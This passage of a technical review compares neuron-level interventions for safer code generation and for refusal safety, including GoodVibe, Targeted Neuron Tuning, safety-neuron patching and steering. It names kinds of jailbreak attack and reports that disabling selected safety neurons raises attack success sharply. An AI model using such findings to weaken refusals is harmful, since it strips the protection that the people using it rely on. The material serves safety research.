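Gradient-selected neurons could beat random ones without having any special connection to security. AdamW, the optimiser in GoodVibe, changes each weight by an amount that depends mostly on the learning rate $\eta$ and much less on the size of the gradient. If every selected weight moves by about $\eta$ in the helpful direction, the training loss changes by roughly

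$$\Delta L \approx -\eta \sum_{\text{selected}} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

The set with the largest gradients lowers the loss fastest when the number of weights and the step size are the same. If one set of 1,000 weights has an average gradient of 0.02 and another has 0.005, the first lowers the loss as much in one step as the second does in four, at least while the gradients stay about the same.

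GoodVibe scores neurons on a different task from the one it trains on, so the neurons it picks may not have the largest gradients during training. But a neuron that strongly affects the model's output on one task will often do so on others too. The main difference between random neurons and the ones GoodVibe picks may therefore be that random neurons need more training.

Thang and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. Training gradient-selected neurons gave an average of 60.5% on C++ after one pass through the data, slightly less than training random neurons apparently gave after two. Training the random neurons with a higher learning rate or for more passes would show whether they eventually match the gradient-selected ones.

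### Sharing updates between neurons

GoodVibe usually makes neurons in the same cluster share an update. Thang and colleagues tested this by training the same neurons with a separate update for each:

| Model | C++: shared | C++: separate | Java: shared | Java: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 86.6 | 73.1 | 71.7 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.9 | 96.7 | 74.3 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.1 | 83.3 | 80.4 | 86.9 |
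| Qwen3-14B | 90.3 | 91.8 | 86.8 | 83.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 89.9 | 94.6 | 91.0 | 87.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.7 | 95.3 | 61.3 | 84.0 |
| Average in the paper | 87.5 | 90.0 | 76.0 | 82.6 |

Separate updates did better on average in both languages. Thang and colleagues argue that separate updates make overfitting more likely, especially on Java, and cite Gemma-3-12B, which "drops from 84.0% to 61.3% without clustering". But in their table, the model scored 84.0% without clustering and 61.3% with it, so their main example of the benefit of clustering is the largest loss from it. That loss also explains much of GoodVibe's poor result for that model on Java.

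Separate updates raise the average number of trainable parameters from 1.9 million to 69.8 million, about 11 times the 6.2 million trained by the LoRA baseline. GoodVibe's best scores and its large parameter savings therefore come from different versions of the method.

Behrouzi, Wu and two colleagues, all of whom also worked on GoodVibe, found a similar result for refusal safety with a closely related method in *NeST* (2026). They train a linear classifier on neurons' activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then select the neurons that count most towards "harmful". Training these neurons in ten text models reduced the share of jailbreak prompts that get an unsafe answer (the attack success rate) from 44.5% to 1.1%. Activations can evidently be a good guide to which neurons to train when the method compares two kinds of prompt rather than picking the most active neurons.

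The attack success rate fell to 0.3% with a separate update for every neuron, and was 1.5% with one shared update for all the selected neurons in a layer. Behrouzi and colleagues offer a possible reason why sharing makes so little difference here. In a model with about a billion parameters, neurons in the same cluster had more similar gradients than neurons in different clusters, so a shared update changed each neuron roughly as its own update would have. But they cluster neurons by their responses across many prompts, while GoodVibe uses importance scores that ignore sign, so its clusters may match the gradients less well.

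Clustering could also have affected the random control in GoodVibe. If randomly chosen neurons are less alike than those chosen by gradient, sharing updates may work less well for them, and some of the gap between the two selection methods would then come from clustering. Thang and colleagues don't report a test of random neurons with separate updates.

### How stable GoodVibe's results are

Thang and colleagues also varied the number of neurons selected from each weight matrix. The C++ average was 82.9% with 10 neurons, 87.5% with 50 and 85.8% with 100. Ten gradient-selected neurons per matrix did much better than random selection, which is the best evidence in the paper that the ranking is informative. Thang and colleagues conclude that ten is too few because security reasoning is spread over more neurons, but the average was less than five points lower with 10 than with 50, and Qwen3-8B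 did slightly better with 10.

The number of training passes made a larger difference. One pass gave 60.5%, two gave 87.5% and three gave 76.0%. Thang and colleagues attribute the fall after the third pass to overfitting or to interference with what the model had already learned. They seem to have tested on the training prompts, judging by the number of test answers. If so, overfitting is a doubtful explanation, because memorising the secure answers should have raised the scores.

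The results for some models look erratic. Gemma-3-12B started at 86.3% on C++, then scored 59.0% after one pass, 87.7% after two and 75.2% after three. Qwen3-14B fell from 90.3% to 69.1% after the third pass, while CodeLlama-7B kept improving and reached 89.2%.

The results for different silhouette thresholds also indicate how much the scores vary. The threshold decides when GoodVibe skips clustering. Raising it reduces clustering, which should bring the results closer to those for separate updates. For Qwen3-14B, the C++ score was 90.3% at a threshold of 0.05, 71.7% at 0.1 and 91.8% with no clustering. It is hard to see why slightly less clustering would lower the score by 19 points when removing it completely does not lower it.

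Chance variation between training runs is a more likely cause. Neurons that are evenly spread can still score about 0.63, well above every threshold tested. If most of GoodVibe's matrices score that high, changing the threshold from 0.05 to 0.1 would leave nearly all the clusters unchanged. The runs at different thresholds would then be close to repeats of one another, yet individual models' scores varied by 2 to 19 points.

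Thang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for these experiments, so the differences of two to five points between settings could be noise. Their default settings scored best in all three sweeps, and choosing the best of several noisy results tends to overstate its performance. The 24-point gap between gradient and random selection is less likely to be noise because it is an average over six models, but one draw of random neurons per model (if that is what they used) is still weak evidence for it.

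### Random neurons in refusal training

The experiments on Targeted Neuron Tuning, which concern refusal safety, do repeat the random control. Shi and colleagues began with Gemma-2B and a set of adversarial requests paired with safe answers. They trained the neurons their method had selected, then trained three random sets of the same size. A classifier measured the share of safe answers:

| Neurons trained | Safe answers |
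|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Random set 1 | 42.5% |
| Random set 2 | 81.9% |
| Random set 3 | 72.9% |
| Targeted neurons | 100.0% |

The random sets average 65.8%, slightly worse than no training. They also differ by as much as 39 points, so a single random set would have been a very unreliable control. If the targeted neurons were no better than a fourth random set, they would still do best a quarter of the time. Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison on four models and four kinds of attack, again with three random sets. Training targeted neurons helped substantially, while training random neurons left the models about as safe as before or less safe, which makes luck a much less plausible explanation.

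Random neurons did much worse in Shi and colleagues' experiments than in GoodVibe, possibly because they were trained so little. Shi and colleagues trained between 113 and 1,024 neurons in their main experiments, while GoodVibe trained 11,200 in CodeLlama-7B. With about 150 updates and a learning rate of 0.00002, AdamW would move each weight by roughly 0.003 at most. Such small changes may be enough for a few very influential neurons but not for random ones.

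A model could also score 100% by refusing everything, particularly after training only on refusals. Shi and colleagues therefore tested their tuned models on 100 harmless requests, and the models refused between 1.75% and 8.25% of them on average. Refusals increased most for LLaMA-3-8B, which had refused none before training.

### Targeted neurons against LoRA

Shi and colleagues also compared Targeted Neuron Tuning with LoRA at equal numbers of trainable parameters. For every model and parameter count, Targeted Neuron Tuning had a higher average percentage of safe answers across the four attacks. For LLaMA-2-7B with the most trainable parameters, it averaged 91.5%, compared with 71.8% for LoRA.

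Much of that lead comes from how they scored the one attack written in Chinese. They counted an answer as safe only if it was also in Chinese, but the two LLaMA models usually replied in English before tuning and often after LoRA. LLaMA-2-7B with LoRA therefore scored 0% on this attack, though it may have refused every request. In another of their experiments, its score on the Chinese attack rose from 2% to 92% when they also counted safe refusals in English.

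Averaging only the three English-language attacks gives a different picture:

| Model | Untuned | LoRA, fewest parameters | Targeted, fewest parameters | LoRA, most parameters | Targeted, most parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.4% | 34.7% | 95.1% | 62.6% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 66.1% | 70.9% | 79.4% | 77.1% | 98.5% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 36.9% | 58.8% | 67.5% | 95.8% | 94.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 62.3% | 87.1% | 91.2% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

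Targeted tuning performs much better on the two small models, but the methods perform about the same on the two larger ones. LoRA's settings may also have hurt its results. One of its two added matrices starts at zero, so it usually needs a higher learning rate than training the weights directly, but Shi and colleagues used the same low rate for both.

Training the targeted neurons did help with attacks the model hadn't seen. When Shi and colleagues trained on three kinds of attack and tested on the fourth, the four models answered safely 88% to 100% of the time if the fourth was in English. Training on a single attack worked less reliably. For Gemma-2B, training on the simplest attack reduced the score on the Chinese-language attack from 76% to 40%.

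### Neurons shared between attacks

To see whether some neurons matter for many attacks, Shi and colleagues selected neurons in Gemma-2B separately for each of three kinds of attack. They found 136 neurons on all three lists and 1,399 on only one. They then trained the 136 shared neurons and, for comparison, 136 drawn at random from the 1,399.

| Kind of attack | Untuned | Shared neurons | Neurons unique to one attack |
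|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fictional scenes | 74.0% | 96.4% | 84.2% |
| Automatically written distractions | 58.9% | 93.1% | 65.2% |
| Requests in Chinese | 76.0% | 100.0% | 72.0% |

Training the shared neurons clearly worked better. Shi and colleagues conclude that the unique neurons interfere with one another across attacks and hinder training.

A simpler explanation is that the comparison set contained fewer useful neurons for each attack. All 136 shared neurons are relevant to every attack by the method's criterion. In the comparison set, each neuron is relevant to only one of the three attacks, so each attack would have about 45 relevant neurons if the lists were similar in length. We would expect weaker results from that alone. Testing for interference would require adding unique neurons to the shared set and checking whether the model became less safe.

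The shared neurons may also just be influential in general, since the selection score does not depend on whether the answer is safe. The lists overlap more when their prompts are similar in style. The two attacks that use long English stories had 45.6% of their neurons in common, while each shared under 30% with the short Chinese requests.

### Random neurons from the same layers

The targeted neurons in Gemma-2B were mostly in the middle layers. A random set drawn from the whole model would be spread more evenly, so it would differ from the targeted set in location as well as in the particular neurons chosen. Perhaps training any neurons in the middle layers would have worked.

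In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) deal with this by taking the same proportion of random neurons from each layer. They study refusal safety in ten languages, in models that accept images. They score each feed-forward neuron by multiplying its average activation by the size of its outgoing weights, without using gradients. They then take the top 3% in each layer on harmful inputs and remove any that also rank in the top 3% on harmless inputs.

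Attack success rates for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

| Version of the model | Harm mainly in the image | Harm mainly in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 30.7% | 19.6% |
| Random neurons trained | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Selected neurons trained | 6.2% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 7.2% | 6.9% |

Training random neurons gave 94% of the improvement from training the selected ones on image risks, and 87% on text risks. Shi, Shen and colleagues call the selected neurons "irreplaceable" targets for training, but their results show that random neurons can replace them with only a small loss. They ran this comparison on one model and list a single random seed, so the gap of one or two points may not be reliable.

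They also trained for much longer than the Targeted Neuron Tuning experiments did, with 9,830 examples and about 1,500 updates, and used a learning rate 30 times higher. That fits the idea that enough training of random neurons can teach a model to refuse. However, *SafeNexus* (2026), which also covers multimodal models, reports that random neurons were substantially less effective than selected ones with the same number of trainable parameters.

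When Shi, Shen and colleagues disabled the selected neurons in the untuned model, attack success rose to 51.2% on image risks and 58.4% on text risks. Disabling random neurons from the same layers left it at 26.1% and 20.7%, close to the original rates. So the model's existing refusals depended heavily on the selected neurons, yet training other neurons produced nearly the same improvement as training the selected ones.

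Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, found a similarly sharp contrast when they added random noise to 1% of the weights in Llama-3-8B. When they chose the weights at random, attack success barely changed, from 15.3% to 15.6%. It rose to 59.1% when they chose the weights ranked highest by their own score, but only to 32.4% when they ranked by the plain gradient. A gradient ranking can therefore find weights that matter for refusals and still miss many that matter more.

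### A good place to train

A small example shows how training a neuron can change a behaviour that depends on information held elsewhere. Suppose an early neuron has an activation $d$ of 1 when code is about to copy text into a buffer without checking its length, and 0 otherwise. A later neuron reads this signal and adds $y$ to the logit for writing a length check:

$$y = 0.2\,d$$

The model detects the danger, but the effect on its output is too weak to make it add the check. Training could raise the weight from 0.2 to 3, and the model would then add it.

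Increasing $y$ by 1 raises the logit by 1, while increasing $d$ by 1 raises it by only 0.2. Ranking by gradient would therefore put the later neuron well ahead of the early neuron that detects the problem. In a control experiment, training the later neuron would easily beat training neurons that don't receive $d$. We would have found a good place to train, but the information about the buffer would still be in the early neuron, whose weights never changed.

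Other neurons might receive $d$ too, and training could make any of them pass it on. Then many different sets of neurons would work, including random sets that were large enough and trained enough. This would explain why training random neurons produced more than half of GoodVibe's gain on C++, even if those neurons don't store code security.

Comparing gradient-selected neurons with random ones can't show whether the selected neurons have a special role in security or just influence the output in general. A better control would select neurons by their gradients on an unrelated question about the same code, then train them on the secure programs. If that worked just as well, GoodVibe's scoring stage would be finding generally influential neurons rather than ones specific to security.

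## Interventions on neurons, and rival accounts of where security is represented

Training a neuron can make a model's code safer without revealing what the neuron did before. Researchers can learn more by changing the neuron's activation while the model is running. They can set it to zero, multiply it, or replace it with its value from another run, and every later layer then uses the new value. This measures the effect of the change directly, whereas a gradient only estimates it from how the output responds to a tiny change.

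The difference between gradients and interventions matters most when a model writes a whole program. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a small early change can lead to a different library call and then to a different program. Token choices are discrete, so there is no gradient connecting an activation to whether the finished program overflows a buffer. Researchers can instead intervene on the activation, let the model finish the program, then compile and attack it.

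Interventions can still miss things if researchers change one neuron at a time. Suppose two neurons both become active when code copies text without checking its length, and together they add this to the logit for a length check:

$$4 \times \min(1,\; a_1 + a_2)$$

If both activations are 1, together they add 4. A tiny change in either activation doesn't change this, so both gradients are zero. Switching off one neuron has no effect either, because the other still adds the full 4. The 4 is removed only if both are switched off.

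A change in the output also doesn't show what the neuron is for. Switching off neurons that the model needs for grammar might reduce buffer overflows because the model writes nonsense. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond, because they hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. Interventions on security neurons also need controls, such as random neurons or an unrelated task.

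### Turning neurons up and down in malware detection

In *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) intervened on feed-forward neurons in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-v0.3-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models had to distinguish 1,500 malicious packages from 1,500 benign ones, all from PyPI, the public collection of Python software. This task differs from both code security and refusal safety because the model judges software that someone else wrote, possibly with bad intentions.

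Dao and colleagues identified neurons that seemed to help malware detection and others that seemed to hinder it. Amplifying the helpful neurons and suppressing the others could raise accuracy. Doing the reverse made the models give nearly the same answer for every package. The size and consistency of these effects depended heavily on the model, and the researchers conclude that each model represents malware detection differently.

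So the neurons affect the answer, but they may not detect malware. Suppose a model flags 40% of the malicious packages and none of the benign ones, which gives it an accuracy of 70%. A neuron that pushes every answer towards "malicious" might raise those shares to 80% and 10%, and accuracy would rise to 85%. The model would be no better at telling the packages apart, only more likely to flag them. If the neuron pushed harder still, the model would flag everything and its accuracy would fall to 50%. We'd expect such neurons to cause a collapse towards one answer, although disabling neurons that do detect malware could also cause it.

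Researchers could separate these explanations by checking how often the model gives a malicious package a higher score than a benign one. Raising every score equally wouldn't change how often this happens. The same check would help with GoodVibe, whose method of scoring neurons can also favour those that push towards "0" or "1" whatever the code contains.

### Copying activations from a safer model

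An older experiment on refusal safety used a more careful intervention. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, started with versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B that they had trained to follow instructions. They then trained a safer version of each and looked for the feed-forward neurons whose activations had changed most. A neuron's score was the root mean square of the change over the tokens of the model's answers:

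$$S_i = \sqrt{\text{average of } \left(a_i^{\text{before}} - a_i^{\text{after}}\right)^2}$$

They tested the top neurons with dynamic activation patching, which copies activations from the safer model into the less safe one. They ran both models on the same prompt, replaced those neurons' activations in the less safe model with the safer model's values, and used the less safe model to generate the next token. They then added that token to the text and repeated the process until the answer was complete. The copied values are ones that a working model actually produces, whereas setting a neuron to zero may put the model in a state it never normally reaches.

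Chen and colleagues patched 20,000 neurons, which is 5.7% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. A separate model scored the harmfulness of the answers, with lower scores meaning safer ones. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, the scores were:

| Model | Less safe version | Less safe version, patched | Safer version | Share of improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
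| Llama-2-7B | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral-7B | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma-7B | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

The paper says that patching recovers over 90% of the safer models' performance. For Gemma, this is true only if we divide the patched score by the safer model's score, and by that measure the unpatched model already had 60%. On HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests, patching recovered 71% to 82% of the improvement. Patching models that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions recovered about two thirds of the gap on BeaverTails. These are still large effects for so few neurons.

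Patching 20,000 random neurons from the same layers had no effect, but in GoodVibe, training random neurons apparently produced over half of the improvement on C++. These results are compatible because patching can only copy what a neuron already does in the safer model, while training can change what the neuron does.

Chen and colleagues' training method may have made the effect look more concentrated. It multiplies each feed-forward activation by a learned number and changes nothing else, so feed-forward neurons accounted for the whole difference between the two versions, and copying all of them would have reproduced the safer model exactly. The experiment shows that a small share of those neurons accounted for most of the difference. With ordinary training, attention might account for some of it.

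The recorded activations also depend on earlier neurons that training changed, so patching could restore a refusal even if an unpatched neuron had detected the harmful request.

Patching would be a useful test of GoodVibe if researchers copied only some of the trained neurons into the original model. Copying all of them would reproduce the trained model exactly, because no other weights differ. Copying only the attention neurons, or only those in the middle blocks, would show which part of the training made the code safer.

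The neurons important for safety also overlapped substantially with those important for helpfulness. When Chen and colleagues gave the shared neurons the activations they had after helpfulness training, the models became less safe, and using the activations from safety training made them less helpful. Training for one behaviour can therefore affect the other even when it changes only carefully chosen neurons.

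### A direction for secure code

None of these interventions changed neurons while a model was writing ordinary code. Researchers who have intervened during code generation have mostly targeted something other than neurons, such as directions in the residual stream.

A direction is a pattern across all the coordinates of the residual stream. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* finds one by showing a model a secure and an insecure version of a program, labelled A and B in random order, and recording the residual stream after each possible answer. The security direction is the difference between the averages:

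$$v_{\text{sec}} = \text{mean}(\text{secure answer}) - \text{mean}(\text{insecure answer})$$

The pairs come from CyberNative, the dataset that GoodVibe also uses, and about 50 of them were enough for a stable result. For example, if the averages were $(1.2, 0.4, -0.3)$ and $(0.8, 0.9, -0.3)$, the direction would be $(0.4, -0.5, 0)$. To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of this vector to its residual stream during generation.

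They measured how similar the directions are with the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones:

| Model | Python and C++ security | C++ and Java security | Python security and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| CodeLlama | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.30 |

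Two random directions with 4,096 coordinates usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the security directions for different languages are very similar. They also seem to contain something more specific than whether the model picked the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers built the correctness direction in much the same way, from working and subtly broken programs, and it was nearly perpendicular to the security direction in the two general-purpose models.

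The paper also argues that models are often aware of a flaw as they write it. In its example, the tokens that point most strongly against the security direction are in a function that hashes passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm, while those that point most strongly along it are in a safer version. "Aware" may be too strong, because a model could associate the name MD5 with insecurity without determining whether this particular use is dangerous.

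In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector in layers 13 to 15 changed many of the model's multiple-choice answers, but adding it in early or late layers had little effect. GoodVibe spreads its neurons evenly across layers, so about 90% of them are outside those three. They may still be useful, since earlier neurons may help to build the direction and later ones may use it. Steering also worked better towards insecure answers than secure ones, perhaps because it is easier to make the model ignore a flaw it recognises than to make it act on one.

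Changing only a few residual-stream coordinates can be a poor way to move activations along a direction. If the security direction were spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, an update to 50 of them could have a cosine similarity of at most $\sqrt{50/4096} = 0.11$ with it. GoodVibe selects 50 such coordinates at the end of each attention and feed-forward part. But it also trains the input weights of feed-forward hidden units, and each of those units writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. The neuron and direction accounts are therefore compatible, since many neurons may together produce the direction. Comparing each hidden unit's outgoing weights with $v_{\text{sec}}$ would show which units contribute most.

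### Attention heads that affect the choice

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, studied attention heads instead. They collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, covering five kinds of flaw. For each head, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell safe from vulnerable programs using the head's output. They then switched the heads off one at a time and measured the change in the model's preference between the two programs in each pair.

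The preference is the difference in average log-probability per token, and a head's effect is the change when its output becomes zero:

$$\Delta = \delta_{\text{head off}} - \delta_{\text{normal}}, \qquad \delta = \mathcal{L}(\text{safe program}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{vulnerable program})$$

Suppose the model normally scores the safe program at −0.50 per token and the vulnerable one at −0.60, so $\delta$ is 0.10. With a head switched off, the scores are −0.58 and −0.56, so $\delta$ is −0.02. The head's effect is −0.12, so the head was making safe code more likely relative to vulnerable code.

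Yan and Yao tested only the 256 heads, out of 1,024, with the most accurate probes. Among these, a head's probe accuracy had almost no correlation with its effect, though the correlation across all the heads could be higher. For each kind of flaw, the head with the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy. Wei and colleagues found a similar gap between probe accuracy and effect in refusal safety.

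Unlike probes, GoodVibe's gradient-based scores measure influence, but on a judgement about finished code rather than on a preference between two programs.

Yan and Yao then steered the heads during generation by adding the average difference between safe and vulnerable programs to the heads' outputs. On average across the five kinds of flaw, this reduced the share of vulnerable programs by 21 percentage points when they chose heads by effect and by 9 when they chose heads by probe accuracy. Steering the heads chosen by effect also reduced the share of correct programs more. Yan and Yao's combined score, which multiplies the share of correct programs by the share that aren't vulnerable, averages 42.2% for both choices and 32.3% for the unsteered model. The score is only a rough guide, because it equals the share of programs that are both safe and correct only if the two properties are independent.

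They did much better with DuoSteer, which adds a second vector for correctness at the heads that most affect correctness. They also compared it with full fine-tuning on 5,000 programs that were both safe and correct:

| Kind of flaw | Original: vulnerable | Original: correct | DuoSteer: vulnerable | DuoSteer: correct | Fine-tuned: vulnerable | Fine-tuned: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7% | 58.8% | 0.0% | 94.1% | 23.5% | 45.1% |
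| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 90.2% | 3.9% | 82.3% | 70.6% | 72.5% |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 25.5% | 37.2% | 27.5% | 47.1% | 2.0% |
| Path traversal | 32.9% | 72.9% | 30.0% | 61.4% | 25.7% | 52.9% |
| Missing certificate checks | 5.9% | 41.2% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% | 51.0% |

Unsafe deserialisation means rebuilding stored objects from untrusted data in a way that can run an attacker's code. Path traversal lets a user reach files outside the intended folder. CodeQL checked for flaws, and GPT-4.1 judged correctness.

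The best results are slightly inflated because Yan and Yao chose the settings for each flaw on the test questions. With settings chosen on separate data, DuoSteer still beat the original model on four of the five flaws. The tests are small, with 51 questions for most flaws, so the apparent increase in missing certificate checks, which is a single program, could be chance. The fall from 33 programs with unsafe deserialisation to none is much harder to attribute to chance.

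The variation between flaws is a problem for any account that locates security in a single place or direction. Probes on 960 heads reached at least 65% accuracy for certificate checks, but none did for path traversal. The steering vector worked best where the training pairs shared a fix. For deserialisation, the fix was usually to replace one dangerous function, while most path traversal pairs had no clear pattern. GoodVibe's score averages over all the flaws in its dataset, so the neurons it selects may mostly reflect the flaws with the most uniform fixes. Separate results for buffer overflows, injection and other flaws would show whether they do.

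After fine-tuning only on safe and correct programs, the model became more vulnerable on two of the five flaws. This is further evidence that imitating secure code doesn't reliably teach a model to write it. The experiment didn't test feed-forward neurons or training restricted to a few units, so we can't infer from it how GoodVibe would have performed. The researchers also disabled only one head at a time, so they could have missed heads that compensate for each other.

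### Knowledge that needs a cue

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* attributes insecure code to "knowledge dormancy", in which the model can write the defence but a task that needs it doesn't trigger that knowledge. Its method, BRACE, lists the flaws likely to occur in the requested code in the prompt, along with descriptions and recommended defences from a standard catalogue.

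On CyberNative requests, models wrote safe code 91.2% of the time with BRACE, compared with 33.9% when the prompt just asked for secure code. The rate was 44.2% when randomly chosen flaws replaced the relevant ones, so a longer prompt with more security language accounts for little of the improvement. When BRACE gave only the names and catalogue numbers of the relevant flaws, the rate was 88.0%, so the models must have already known most of the defences.

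The models may have been worse at noticing the risk. Choosing the relevant flaws also takes security knowledge, and in BRACE's main configuration a separate model chooses them. When the code-writing models instead reviewed and repaired their own drafts, they reached only 54.9%. We can conclude that the models know how to prevent a flaw once it is named, but not that they would have thought of it themselves.

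This is compatible with GoodVibe's success, since training might make the model use that knowledge more reliably. But a fixed change to the weights can do this for several flaws only if the model's activations already distinguish a request that risks SQL injection from one that risks a buffer overflow. *Security-by-Design* offers some evidence that they do, since activations in Llama-3.1-8B formed separate clusters for different kinds of flaw, but these were measured after the model had read the insecure code. It is harder to tell whether the activations distinguish the flaws before the model starts writing.

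Cues and steering also seem to work differently inside the model. Yan and Yao gave Llama a list of pitfalls for each kind of flaw, much as BRACE does, and measured how this changed the heads they had found influence safety. The change was almost perpendicular to their steering vectors. For unsafe deserialisation, the list reduced vulnerable programs from 64.7% to 11.8%, but correct programs also fell, from 58.8% to 15.7%. So quite different internal changes can make code safer, and training GoodVibe's neurons may be one of several ways to do that rather than a way to activate the model's own security mechanism.

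### Neurons for C++ rather than security

GoodVibe selects its C++ neurons using questions about C++ code. A neuron that helps the model understand pointers could affect the answer to "is this secure?" and to many other questions about C++, so it could score highly without being specific to security.

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, found evidence of neurons specialised for particular languages. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. Like Thang and colleagues, they looked for neurons in both the attention and feed-forward parts. Their score for neuron $n$ and language $L$ multiplies the size of the activation by the size of its gradient when the model predicts code $s$ in that language:

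$$\text{PLS}(n, L) = \text{average over } s \text{ of } |a_n(s)| \times \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(s)}{\partial a_n(s)}\right|$$

A neuron counted as language-specific if it was in the top 1% and its score for one language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other. A neuron with scores of 0.9 for C++, 0.5 for Java and less for the others would qualify, but it would not if its Java score were 0.8, even though it would matter just as much for C++. Under 0.7% of the neurons in Llama qualified, with 4,656 for Python but only 315 for Go.

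The researchers had first tried an older measure, designed for human languages, which picks neurons by how selectively they become active. Interventions showed that its labels were unreliable. Switching off the "Python" neurons reduced the share of problems solved by 7.7% in Python, 36.4% in JavaScript and 20.3% in Java, relative to the original shares. Switching off the "Java" neurons slightly improved performance in Java. Security neurons could be mislabeled in the same way.

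Switching off the neurons that the older measure classed as language-agnostic, about 1% of the total, reduced the score to zero in all five languages. GoodVibe selects about 0.8% of the neurons in Llama-3-8B, so a set that size could easily include many that the model needs to write any code at all.

Researchers could test for the confound by adapting Yin and colleagues' rule. They would score every neuron on judging the security of C++ and again on ordinary C++ prediction, then keep only those that rank much higher on security. They would compare ranks because the two kinds of score have different scales. They could also select neurons using Java, then train only those neurons on secure C++. If this worked nearly as well as training neurons selected on C++, the C++ explanation would be much less plausible. The similar security directions across languages suggest that the model has a shared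 representation of security, but it may not be located in GoodVibe's neurons.

This may not matter much to someone who only wants safer C++, because training C++ neurons on secure C++ could work well. But it would matter for other languages, and the training would also affect C++ code that has no security problem.

### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Researchers disagree about whether individual neurons are sensible units to study. Many moved away from them because a single neuron often responds to seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* supports their view for AlexNet, an image-recognition network, where combinations of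 neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons.

Several researchers challenged this view in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reported in January that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that researchers often use to extract concepts. In October, Cammarata made a bolder claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, and he now thinks he misread one of the best-known examples of superposition, which he had helped to find.

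Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. From early checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and notes that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those networks to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which a judge model used to distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Security would require a harder test, since a description of a security neuron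 would need to distinguish a vulnerable program from a nearly identical safe one.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what neurons add to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that models usually spread a fact over many neurons, so making a model get the fact wrong requires changing many of them. The neurons involved generally had an understandable connection to the fact.

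Two replies on LessWrong, a discussion forum, questioned how far Goodfire's results generalise. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons' apparent selectivity came largely from how the models assign tokens to experts, though inneratom-ai hasn't checked this in the model Goodfire used.

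These counts make it harder to believe that anyone could understand a large model's behaviour by examining a few neurons. They don't refute Cammarata's estimate, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token even if each had a single clear job.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used and whether the findings hold for gibberish, new patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and jailbreaks. The objection has more force for refusal safety, where the prompts are deliberately unusual. GoodVibe's threat model covers ordinary requests for code, which are probably closer to the texts on which researchers usually study neurons.

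### What the dispute means for training selected neurons

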